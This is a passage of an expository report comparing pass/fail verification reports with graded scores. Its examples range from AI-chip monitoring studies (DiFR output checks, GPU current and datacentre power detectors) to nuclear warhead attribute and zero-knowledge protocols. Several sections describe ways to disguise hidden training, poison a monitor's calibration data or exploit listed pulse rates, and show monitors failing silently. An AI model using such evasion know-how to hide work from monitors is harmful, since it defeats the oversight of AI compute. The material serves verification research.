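*Distributed Bayesian Detection Under Unknown Observation Statistics* (2012) notes that earlier studies of dependent sensors assumed that the joint distribution of the sensors' readings was known. It proposes estimating this distribution from the sensors' short reports and using each estimate to adjust their reporting rules for the next round. An inspector who did this would learn more about the prover's readings with every adjustment, so the prover might well refuse.

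Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing which patients are ill. Three pass/fail tests have eight possible patterns of results, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, and a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each test. Estimating all seven leaves no data to check whether the tests are independent. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates. Treating one imperfect test as infallible gave even worse estimates, so a verifier could be misled by judging the other layers against the one it trusts most.

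Calibration raises the same difficulty. Suppose a meter ages and its readings drift down by half a standard deviation. With the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, its false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.24%, and its detection rate for a violation that raises readings by 2 standard deviations falls from 37% to 20%. At a compliant site, a healthy meter has a 37% chance of reporting a hundred passes in a row and the drifting meter has a 79% chance, so a hundred passes are weak evidence of which one the verifier has. The average of a hundred readings would be accurate to about 0.1 standard deviations, which would make the drift obvious.

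Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, calls a failure loud if the monitor raises alarms on permitted work and silent if it misses forbidden work and raises no alarm. A verifier who receives only alarms can't distinguish a silent failure from compliance. As a safeguard, the verifier can run a positive control, giving the monitor work known to be forbidden and checking for an alarm, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every fault.

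A pass/fail report also makes the control test less useful. If forbidden work produces readings that average 2.4, a layer with a threshold of 2.33 will flag it slightly more than half the time. If the readings average 6, the layer will almost always flag it. A single control test could easily come back as "fail" in both cases, so the verifier would need to repeat it many times to find out which kind of layer it had installed.

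## What have tests on AI chips and AI outputs shown?

Most of the layers in the last three sections were invented examples with bell curves and round numbers. Since late 2025, researchers have tested several checks on real AI chips and model outputs, and one on simulated data centres. Most of these checks compute a score and compare it with a cutoff, so the published results give some idea of how much evidence the cutoff discards.

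### Small mismatches and large ones

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, adds random noise generated from a starting value called a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed to check whether a provider ran the model it claimed to run. The verifier repeats the calculation with the same model, text and seed, and should get the same token. Rounding differences between chips occasionally change which token is picked, but about 98% or more of an honest provider's tokens usually match.

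When the tokens differ, the gap between their totals shows how serious the difference is:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $t^*$ is the provider's token, $\hat t$ is the verifier's, $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the noise, and the temperature $T$ scales the noise. Rounding can easily cause a gap of 0.02 but almost never one of 5. A verifier who records only whether the tokens match counts either gap as one mismatch.

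Karvonen and colleagues tried both kinds of score and call the plain match an "inherently worse classifier", because it discards most of what the gap reveals. They generated roughly a million tokens for each of several honest set-ups and several deliberately faulty ones. Their statistics for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, show where the loss comes from:

| What the provider ran | Tokens that match | Gap exceeded by one token in 1,000 |
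|---|---|---|
| The declared set-up | 99% | 0.21 |
| A bug that affects 1% of tokens | 99% | 2.37 |
| Lower precision in the model's working memory | 97% | 1.33 |
| A narrower choice of candidate tokens | 97% | 3.36 |
| Weights rounded to four bits each | 92% | 3.11 |

The bug makes the model choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, regardless of their probabilities. Both choices are often reasonable, so the match rate barely changes, but the largest gaps grow about tenfold.

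The spread of the match scores implies that about 0.8% of tokens mismatch in the declared set-up and about 1.2% with the bug. A verifier who checks 2,000 tokens and tolerates 1% false alarms would detect the bug about a third of the time by counting every mismatch. Counting only severe mismatches, where the gap is above 2.37 or the verifier's settings would have excluded the token, would raise that to about 89%. Both rules reduce each token to one bit, so the difference comes entirely from the cutoff. A verifier who didn't know which fault to expect might not choose the better cutoff.

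### How many tokens does it take?

A provider that secretly rounds its model's weights to four bits gets a cheaper and somewhat worse model, and could use the freed capacity for undeclared work. Karvonen and colleagues measure how well a batch of tokens exposes this by the chance that a batch from a faulty provider scores higher than one from an honest provider. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also calculate a stricter version, on the same scale, that considers only cutoffs flagging at most 1% of honest batches. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of their three models:

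| Evidence | Tokens in the batch | AUC | AUC with false alarms under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Output tokens | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compressed activations | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Compressed activations | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Compressed activations | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's main figures are 300 output tokens, or 2 with activations. A verifier who has to keep false accusations rare would want closer to 1,000 tokens, or 4 with activations.

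Activations are the thousands of numbers that a model computes internally at each token. The provider multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know to compress them into a short list, and the verifier measures how far that list is from the one it computed itself. A matching token gives no direct evidence about the calculation behind it, and more than nine in ten tokens still match after four-bit rounding. But the activations differ a little at every token, so every token adds evidence.

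Checking activations can't verify how the provider chose its tokens, however. A provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and submit valid activations. When the provider uses the wrong seed, the stricter AUC for activations stays at about 0.51 even with 16 tokens, while checking output tokens detects the wrong seed almost perfectly after 100 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks where the stakes are high.

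### When averaging hides the evidence

A graded score can also lose information if the verifier averages it badly. Karvonen and colleagues average the gaps over a batch. A token that the verifier's settings exclude has an infinite gap, so one such token would make the average infinite. They therefore clip the gaps, counting any gap above a cap as equal to the cap.

Clipping is a partial form of thresholding. If the cap were smaller than every non-zero gap, all mismatches would count the same and the score would again record only match or mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a percentile of the gaps that honest providers produce. The 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting rounded weights, but detecting rare bugs required the 99.999th, because the evidence of them is in the few largest gaps. Choosing the right cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than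 a factor of five.

On Qwen3-30B, the average gap couldn't separate the two-token bug from the ordinary differences between honest set-ups. Setting all but the most extreme gaps to zero before averaging separated the two perfectly with 10,000 tokens, using the same scores.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier using 30 features of each trace distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

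Gargiulo and Kulp then tested several ways of disguising training. One left a distinctive trace in only about 1% of the recording, so it barely changed features computed over all five seconds. The classifier caught 48–88% of these cases when it had learned from other disguises but not this one. A second test looked for a single deep dip in the current, which appears when the chip updates the model's weights. Flagging a recording when either test indicated training raised detection to at least 98%.

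The any-one rule works here because the evidence of the violation is concentrated in one place. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the second test's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it. New kinds of permitted work might still trigger the test.

### One cutoff for every machine

TOPLOC, an earlier method for checking model outputs, records the 128 largest activations in a model's last layer and applies the same threshold to every model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this threshold fails to detect small changes such as rounded weights. They detected four-bit rounding from a few tokens by giving TOPLOC's records to a classifier calibrated on each model's honest runs, so the records contained evidence that the shared threshold missed.

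A single cutoff on the match rate fails because honest providers' rates vary so much between models and set-ups. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of tokens match on every honest set-up, and 97% match if the provider lowers the precision of the working memory. On Qwen3-30B, about 99.9% match when the provider and verifier use identical equipment, but only 95% match if an honest provider uses different software. Any cutoff low enough to pass this honest provider also passes the Llama provider that lowered the precision.

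Karvonen and colleagues judged the software differences on Qwen3-30B too large to count as noise and left those runs out of their main comparison. In a treaty, negotiators would have to decide which differences count as noise, and a pass would mean that the provider was within the range they had agreed to call honest.

Scores were more useful than a verdict when Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies selling access to Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each company by its average gap over about 500,000 tokens and compared the scores with those of known set-ups. One company's score was close to that of eight-bit weights, which is what it advertised. Two others diverged more, and a manual check found that both used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A bare "fail" would not have distinguished the old template from a secretly degraded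 model.

Classifiers for chips also have to work on machines that their designers never measured. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power draw, sampled once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. When they trained it on eight kinds of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. When they trained it on a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%.

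Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version fitted to ordinary work missed one of three hidden training runs completely. The version also fitted to disguised training caught all three, but it labelled every recording of reading users' prompts, a permitted activity, as training. Kimpson could not fully reproduce the original accuracy, so the exact rates may not carry over. A verifier who received only the label "training" from the second classifier would have no reason to suspect that it was reacting to prompts.

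### A signal strong enough to survive two thresholds

Kimpson's own monitor checks whether a chip is doing only what its operator declared, without using examples of forbidden work. A coil around the power cables of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software split the recording into five-second windows and scored each one on how much it differed from the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

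The monitor flags a window if its score is higher than the scores of 95% of the windows in a separate calibration recording. It then raises an alarm when 3 of 5 consecutive windows are flagged, which is a k-of-n rule applied over time.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, inside declared text generation. The recording cut off four bursts, and the monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It still detected all 188 when Kimpson set the first threshold so that anywhere from 1% to 10% of calibration windows exceeded it, and when the alarm rule ranged from 2 of 3 windows to 5 of 5.

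Reducing the scores to one bit lost almost nothing here because the scores for declared work and hidden training hardly overlapped. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and hidden training between 0.66 and 0.71, and only the first window of each text-generation run caused the overlap. Any sensible cutoff sorts nearly all windows correctly. The problem with strict thresholds that the efficiency formula predicts applies to weak signals, and this signal was strong.

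The gap was narrow, though. The hidden run that looked most like declared work never scored below 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. Redrawing the short calibration recordings gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641. The recordings also come from one chip and one small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the monitor.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The chip generated text for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Although there were no alarms in that half hour, the true rate during text generation could still be as high as about six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour if each chip had its own monitor. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would need to combine evidence across chips, and it would then matter whether they had scores or only alarms.

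### A monitor that stopped raising alarms

Kimpson calls the recordings of declared work the reference. One part of it teaches the monitor what declared work looks like, and the other part sets the threshold. Leaving something out of one part can have opposite effects depending on the other:

| Work used to teach the monitor | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training detected | Alarms on declared work |
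|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompts, idle | Text generation, idle | 0.629 | 100% | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 0.569 | 100% | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | 0.786 | 0% | None |

The detection column covers training that ran at the same time as declared work. Unlike the second monitor, the third gives no obvious sign when it fails. It was not trained on idle chips, so idle windows score very high, and including them in the calibration raises the threshold above the scores of hidden training. It also missed all 188 bursts on the test day.

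An inspector who received only alarms would prefer the third monitor to the first because it had no false alarms. The second and third monitors compute identical scores because they learned from the same recordings. Training alongside declared work scored between 0.569 and 0.786, while about 95% of the text generation in the calibration recording scored below 0.569. An inspector with the scores would see them rise whenever the hidden training started, whatever the threshold was. The idle scores would also look odd, since an idle chip should not look more suspicious than one at work.

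A positive control, the test described in the previous section that uses known forbidden work, would reveal this fault without the scores. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all windows of openly run training, while the silent monitor flagged 0.17% of them, so a single test could tell them apart.

An operator could weaken the test by running some training while inspectors record the calibration data that serves as its reference. The threshold allows 5% of calibration windows to score above it, so when training made up about 5% of the windows, the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work, but it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so the inspector's test would have passed.

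Kimpson recommends tests that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar method for model outputs, in which the verifier introduces a small known fault, measures its score and treats that score as the limit of acceptable noise.

Inspectors should also watch the reference being recorded, and spread the recording over several days. An exploratory check using a reference recorded in about four minutes flagged 29% of the text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run the reference came from, a failure that is at least easy to notice.

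### Adding up a day of evidence

A state may not accept monitors on individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examine what one power meter on a whole facility could detect. Their method uses moment-to-moment variation in power, which the previous section's bound on hidden work from total energy ignores. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication between chips, so their power draw pulses. The method looks for a regular pulse whose rate drifts slowly.

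Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated power data because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected training in at least 96% of five-minute windows when the operator did not try to hide it. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32% because it smooths away the pulse before a score is computed. A prover might ask for a slower meter to protect its secrets, and the verifier would need to know how much evidence that removes.

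The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of windows. In small experiments, it also made the operator use 93% more computing to reach the same result. A verifier could still catch such an operator by watching for longer, and Kimpson and colleagues compared two ways to combine results from many windows. The simpler one decides whether to flag each window, then counts the flags. A compliant site would get about 3 flags in a day's 288 windows and would get 10 or more on fewer than one day in 1,000, so 10 flags would be grounds for an alarm.

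The other method keeps the graded scores. For each window, the verifier works out $p$, the share of windows from compliant sites that score at least as high. It converts this to

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiplies the results together as the windows come in. At a compliant site $e$ averages 1, and the chance that the running product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The alarm sounds when it does.

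| Share of compliant windows scoring as high | Multiplier $e$ | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 35 | Flag |
| 0.99% | 5.0 | Flag |
| 1.1% | 4.8 | No flag |
| 50% | 0.7 | No flag |

The counting rule treats the first two rows as equally suspicious and the third as not suspicious. The multiplying rule gives almost the same weight to the second and third rows and much more to the first. The multiplying rule caught more hidden training runs, and in 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites it raised three false alarms to the counting rule's two. It also lets the verifier stop at any time, which usually reduces detection power somewhat. The counting rule works only if the verifier fixes the observation period in advance.

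Against the most effective disguise, the multiplying rule flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. About one run in eight would probably go undetected however long the verifier watched, because the product did not grow on average. At a compliant site, an ordinary window multiplies the product by less than 1, so after a day the product would typically have shrunk to around $10^{-24}$. A verifier would therefore have to restart the calculation regularly to catch training that began later, and each restart would use up some of the false-alarm allowance.

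The tracker also scores each window using only the single best path of pulse rates. Adding up the evidence for all possible paths instead raised detection from 28% to 36% of windows for the same disguise, and from 45% to 61% for another. This analysis happens before any report leaves the meter, so it would not require the prover to disclose more.

An alarm from this tracker means only that the power has a regular pulse. In a test of related detectors, five kinds of load that trained no model, including an ordinary inference service with periodic requests, triggered an alarm at least 97% of the time. One of the five pulsed like a chip's own power-management system, whose pulse Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. They suggest keeping a list of each facility's known pulses. An inspector would need the pulse rate as well as the alarm to use the list, and a prover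 that knew the list could make its training pulse at a listed rate.

### Two instruments on the same work

Some of these experiments come close to combining layers. Kimpson ran the declared-work monitor and a classifier that detects training on the same current measurements. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. Both detected all 188 bursts of hidden training. Together, the two one-bit reports can distinguish an undeclared job from undeclared training, which the monitor's score alone could not do because both kinds of work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. But both detectors use the same sensor, so a fault in the coil could cause errors in both.

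Rahman and Tajdari recorded 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using the chip's own power reading and a smart plug at the wall. The wall reading was normally about 76 watts higher than the chip's. Several methods of disguising a workload made the rest of the computer work much harder, which raised the difference to between 180 and 230 watts. A wall reading of 400 watts is therefore normal if the chip reports about 324 watts, but suspicious if it reports 200. Each reading could look normal on its own, so a verifier who received only a pass for each would miss the suspicious difference.

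Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor combining the two readings would detect disguises that the chip's readings miss, but they did not build one. They also argue that every added layer makes evasion harder, since a cheat must get past all of them. That is true if a fail from any layer raises the alarm, but then the false alarms add up too. Their classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of 30-second windows, which would be about 88 windows a day on a single compliant chip if the errors fell at random.

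Their classifier gives each window a probability of training, which a verifier could convert into a score. Because they weighted the two classes equally when fitting the classifier, a probability of 75% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3, or a score of 1.1. The verifier could add this to the score from a network tap if the errors of the two were independent and the site's workloads resembled those in the classifier's training data.

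None of these five studies combines several layers and compares the results of using scores and pass/fail answers. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that sensors could be combined, but do not test this. Rahman and Tajdari's paired recordings could support a first attempt at the comparison. It would need detection rates for both methods at the same combined false-alarm rate, and a third result from analysing the two power readings together.

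## What did nuclear warhead inspections learn from pass/fail displays?

In the late 1990s, nuclear weapons scientists verifying plutonium faced the same choice between reporting scores and reporting only pass or fail. US–Russian treaties limit deployed weapons, which inspectors count by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering warheads in storage or on their way to dismantlement would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead. Neutron and gamma-ray detectors can do this, but their raw data would also reveal how the warhead is built.

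The usual solution was the information barrier, the device with red and green lights described in the first section. Its detectors and computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and both sides have to trust it. The host, which owns the warhead, needs to know that no secret information gets out, and the inspector needs to know that a green light comes from a real measurement.

Scientists developed two kinds of check to run behind the barrier. An attribute check tests whether the object has properties both sides agreed on in advance, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation pattern with that of a reference object the inspector already accepts as genuine. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, write that specialists generally consider template checks harder to cheat. One American template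 instrument correctly told apart 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test. But a template is itself secret and has to be stored between inspections, and from the 1990s most of the work went into attribute checks.

### Six green lights

The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency to work out how the agency could inspect plutonium from weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a filter that turns each measurement into a pass or fail. The parties chose three attributes: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons material), and the mass is above a threshold. After four years of meetings, they still had not agreed on the mass threshold.

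In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a system that checked six attributes to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It had two gamma-ray detectors and a neutron counter. A small computer combined their results where necessary, compared them with thresholds and sent yes/no answers to the display (White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*).

| Attribute | Condition for a pass |
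|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma-ray lines stand out by five standard deviations |
| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 g of plutonium |
| Age | Chemical separation before 1 January 1997 |
| No oxide | At least one of two signs of oxide is missing |
| Symmetry | None of eight detector banks is more than 15% from their average |

The scientists first measured two unclassified samples in an open mode, which shows the full data. One was an asymmetric stack of plates with too much plutonium-240 for a weapon, and the other was 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode, which shows only pass/fail lights, and measured what *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* identifies as a nuclear weapon pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, which passed. The Russians picked the oxide sample to be measured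 again in secure mode, to see whether the lights agreed with the earlier data.

The scientists also showed that if somebody tried to breach the barrier, a separate circuit called the security watchdog would cut the power to the whole system. The detectors kept their data in memory that goes blank without power, so the shutdown left no data to steal, but it also left the inspector without a result. A host that expected a red light could therefore gain by causing a breach, so a treaty using such a system would need a rule for shutdowns.

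The display gave one answer per attribute, and an object matched its declaration only if every answer was right. False alarms therefore add up, as they do under the any-one rule in the five-layer example. If each attribute wrongly failed 1% of genuine warheads, 5.9% would fail at least one attribute, or about 59 in an arsenal of 1,000.

Individual attributes also combined several measurements into one pass or fail. An object failed the symmetry test if even one of the eight detector banks deviated. It failed the oxide test only if a parameter from the neutron count was above 0.5 and a particular gamma-ray line stood out by three standard deviations. An object far over the neutron limit would still have passed as oxide-free if its gamma-ray line stood out by only 2.9 standard deviations.

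An object might have 505 g of plutonium, an isotopic ratio of 0.099, a 14% deviation in one detector bank and that faint oxide line. If the measurements were exact, the inspector would see six passes, just as for a real pit. Real measurements have errors, so the result would depend partly on chance. If the mass reading scattered by 25 g, an object with 510 g would pass the mass test about two times in three. An inspector who had the readings could see that the first object had barely passed four tests.

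Seeing the readings would not be enough to compute a likelihood ratio. The inspector would also need to know how often genuine warheads give such readings, which is part of what the host keeps secret. The host could supply those figures to a computer behind the information barrier, but the inspector could not check them.

### What the lights concealed

A threshold hides the true value only if the two are some distance apart. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, point out that the check loses relevance if the distance is so large that objects other than warheads also have the attributes. They suggest that the 500 g threshold may have allowed for shielding inside the container, which lowers the reading.

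The United States has declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 g, and that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. A state that melted down a single 4 kg pit could make seven objects of about 570 g, each of which would pass the mass test. It might then get credit for dismantling seven warheads after giving up one. This would not work with a threshold of 2 kg, which Yan and Glaser report for a later Russian-built system. But the inspector then learns from every pass that the warhead contains more than 2 kg.

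The host also knows the thresholds once the parties have fixed them, so it knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research made this objection in their first proposal for an alternative, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

The pass/fail display made faults hard to diagnose, even for the engineers who built it. Two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. According to Langner and colleagues, the team spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. They suggested letting the host alone read error codes through the barrier, so the inspector would still not learn why a measurement had failed.

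Testing the system with known samples is of limited help because the samples may be quite unlike the warheads. They have to be unclassified, since an inspector can't verify a classified reference sample without learning what is in it.

Yan and Glaser describe how the electronics could harm either side. A hidden trapdoor might make the system accept fakes, and a hidden side channel might send secrets to the inspector. The host would probably supply the parts. In a 2014 paper in the INMM workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, the Princeton group explains why inspecting those parts may not help. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which leaves the visible wiring unchanged. The inspector could take some of the chips home and pull them apart, but generally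 could not examine the system again after it had measured a warhead. Sabotage that took effect only during the inspection would leave no trace.

Engineers tried to reduce this risk. One American system used ordinary commercial hardware and software, bought without telling the seller what they were for. This made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because commercial products include functions the task doesn't need, and their designs are rarely open. Russian engineers built a three-attribute system with a minimal open-source operating system. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes how they showed it to a joint audience at Sarov in June 2009. The system's secure mode again showed only red and green lights. China completed its own six-attribute system in 2011.

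None of these systems has verified warheads under a treaty. MacArthur (2001) specified one that would measure four attributes at Russia's Mayak storage site. But Russia decided to store only plutonium it had converted into unclassified forms, and the parties never used attribute measurements on warhead components there.

### Does secrecy require a single bit?

Göttsche and Kirchner note that attributes could have had graded outputs, although every attribute proposed up to 2014 had a yes-or-no output. Padilla demonstrates one way to grade them in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*. Each gamma ray adds one, zero or minus one to a running total, depending on whether its energy suggests the expected material. The device never stores a spectrum, and the total shows how confident inspectors can be that the material is present. The total would still need screening,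 because it grows with the amount of radiation that escapes.

Even a pass/fail display can reveal information the host wants to hide. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, analyse a simulated barrier that displays only "valid" or "invalid". A valid item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. At one setting, the display could disclose nearly 0.8 bits of this one-bit secret to an inspector with the most favourable prior knowledge. For example, if the inspector already knew that the container held either a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with cobalt, a "valid" result would indicate yttrium.

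How much a report reveals depends on how its contents relate to the secret, and the number of digits is a poor guide. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston presented a design for a measurement that the inspector can see in full and that contains no secret information if the host is honest.

### A measurement with the answer already in it

In a simplified version of the protocol, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. She prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each, and Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

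If the cups held 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but Bob would pour the wrong cup into each bucket half the time and get 110 and 90. After five rounds, there would be a 97% chance that Bob had caught her.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, use bubble detectors, which are vials of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble. They contain no electronics. An inspection goes as follows:

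1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead at random, for example from deployed missiles. Both sides seal it and the items for comparison in containers.
2. The two sides agree on a count $N_{max}$, such as 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would register with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector names the angles and detector positions to measure.
4. The host, in private, works out the count $N_{exp}$ that a genuine warhead would produce at each position. It then exposes the detectors to neutrons until they contain the difference:

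$$N_{pre} = N_{max} - N_{exp}$$

5. The host presents the preloaded detectors in pairs, under opaque covers. The inspector decides which of each pair goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test.
6. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds bubbles to the detectors behind it.
7. The inspector counts the bubbles. Every detector should contain about $N_{max}$.

Random variation in the neutron counts could reveal the secret. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Suppose the host preloaded a detector with exactly 600 bubbles and the warhead added 400 on average. The total would average 1,000, but only the 400 would vary, so the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{400} = 20$. An inspector who repeated the measurement could work back from 20 to 400. The protocol therefore makes the preload random too, with a variance of 600. The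 variances then add up to 1,000, and the standard deviation is 31.6 however many neutrons the warhead lets through.

An honest inspection produces numbers that the inspector could have generated without it. If the host cheats, the counts differ from $N_{max}$ and reveal part of the secret pattern, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

### How well it detects fakes

Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 367 detectors and a test object whose tungsten rings a cheating host had replaced with lead. Their best test squared the difference between each count and 1,000, then averaged the squares. With the cutoff set so that 5% of genuine items failed, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss less than 1% of fakes. Other standard tests needed up to 150 detectors.

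A simplified calculation shows how much this soft fusion contributes. If the mismatch were equal at all 60 detectors, these error rates would imply that each count was off by only about one standard deviation, or 32 bubbles. If each detector reported only pass or fail, and a single fail rejected the item, the 60 detectors would catch about 47% of fakes instead of 99% at the same 5% false-alarm rate. This rule would do better in the simulation, where the mismatch was uneven. Counting the fails at a well-chosen threshold would also do much better, but would need roughly 75 detectors to match the 99%.

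Longer exposures raise $N_{max}$, which makes smaller changes visible. A change that alters the count by 2% of $N_{max}$ is 0.6 standard deviations when $N_{max}$ is 1,000 and 1.4 when it is 5,000. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) uses 5,000 for a harder simulated case, where the host has removed 543 g of tungsten, 7% of the total.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) later ran an experiment with real neutrons, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a hood to stand in for a warhead, and used seven detectors with $N_{max}$ at 1,191. The matching object gave counts flat to within the expected noise. Of four fakes, the test clearly exposed three: one with the pattern reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube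 missing.

In the fourth test, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would produce counts at least as far from flat as those measured 1.3% of the time. A pass/fail display would have shown a fail if set to a 5% false-alarm rate and a pass if set to 1%. An inspector who has the counts can see that the result is close and ask for another measurement. If that also came out at 1.3%, the combined probability would be about 0.16%. An inspector with a pass/fail display and a 1% cutoff would see two passes.

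The random choice in step 5 limits what a host can gain by preparing false detectors. Suppose ten objects are on the table, nine of them fakes with preloads to match. The host escapes if the inspector happens to give the one genuine preload to the one genuine object, which has a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise, if a mismatch goes unnoticed at most 10% of the time, the total chance of escape is at most

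$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

Philippe and colleagues think this might be enough to deter cheating, and repeating the inspection would lower it.

### The Sandia review

In September 2014, Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, gathered specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control to examine the protocol. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, praise the inspector's last-minute choice, which builds confidence even if the host owns the equipment. They saw several weaknesses:

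- **The reference.** The protocol proves only that the objects are alike. If none of them is a warhead that the inspector trusts, they could all be empty containers. The reference must also stay under joint guard and be present at every later inspection.
- **Repetition.** A cryptographic proof can repeat its challenge many times in seconds. A neutron measurement might take hours, so the panel doubted that anyone would make many more than tens per object.
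- **Leaks from honest mistakes.** If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would count the preload alone and could read off the whole secret. If the warhead were slightly out of place, its edges would appear as bands of high and low counts.
- **Proving that it can reject.** An inspector will want to see the system fail a fake, but a failed test exposes part of the preload.

Secrets can also leak slowly over many inspections. An error of three bubbles in 1,000 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to detect in one inspection. If it recurred at the same detector, it would add up to about three standard deviations over 900 inspections. Combining results can therefore reveal accidentally leaked secrets, just as it can strengthen weak evidence of cheating.

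According to *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the shorter account by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, the panel suggested shuffling the detectors before the inspector reads their counts. The designers had already raised this idea in a note to their 2013 paper. Shuffling hides where the warhead differs from the reference and doesn't affect the squared-difference test. But it also removes some evidence, because a fake's wrong counts tend to be next to each other. The panel was unsure whether even shuffled counts would be safe if their variance was abnormal.

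To guard against honest mistakes, Glaser and Goldston proposed letting the host look at the results first. To stop the host from altering them, the inspector would photograph the detectors beforehand without developing the film. Once the host had confirmed that the counts were flat, it would release the detectors, and the inspector could compare them with the photographs. In the 2016 experiment, a counter checked that the source had delivered the agreed number of neutrons, and the researchers proposed that each side bring its own counter. A host could also demonstrate a rejection with unclassified objects like the steel and aluminium cubes, though this would not prove that the system could detect changes to a real warhead.

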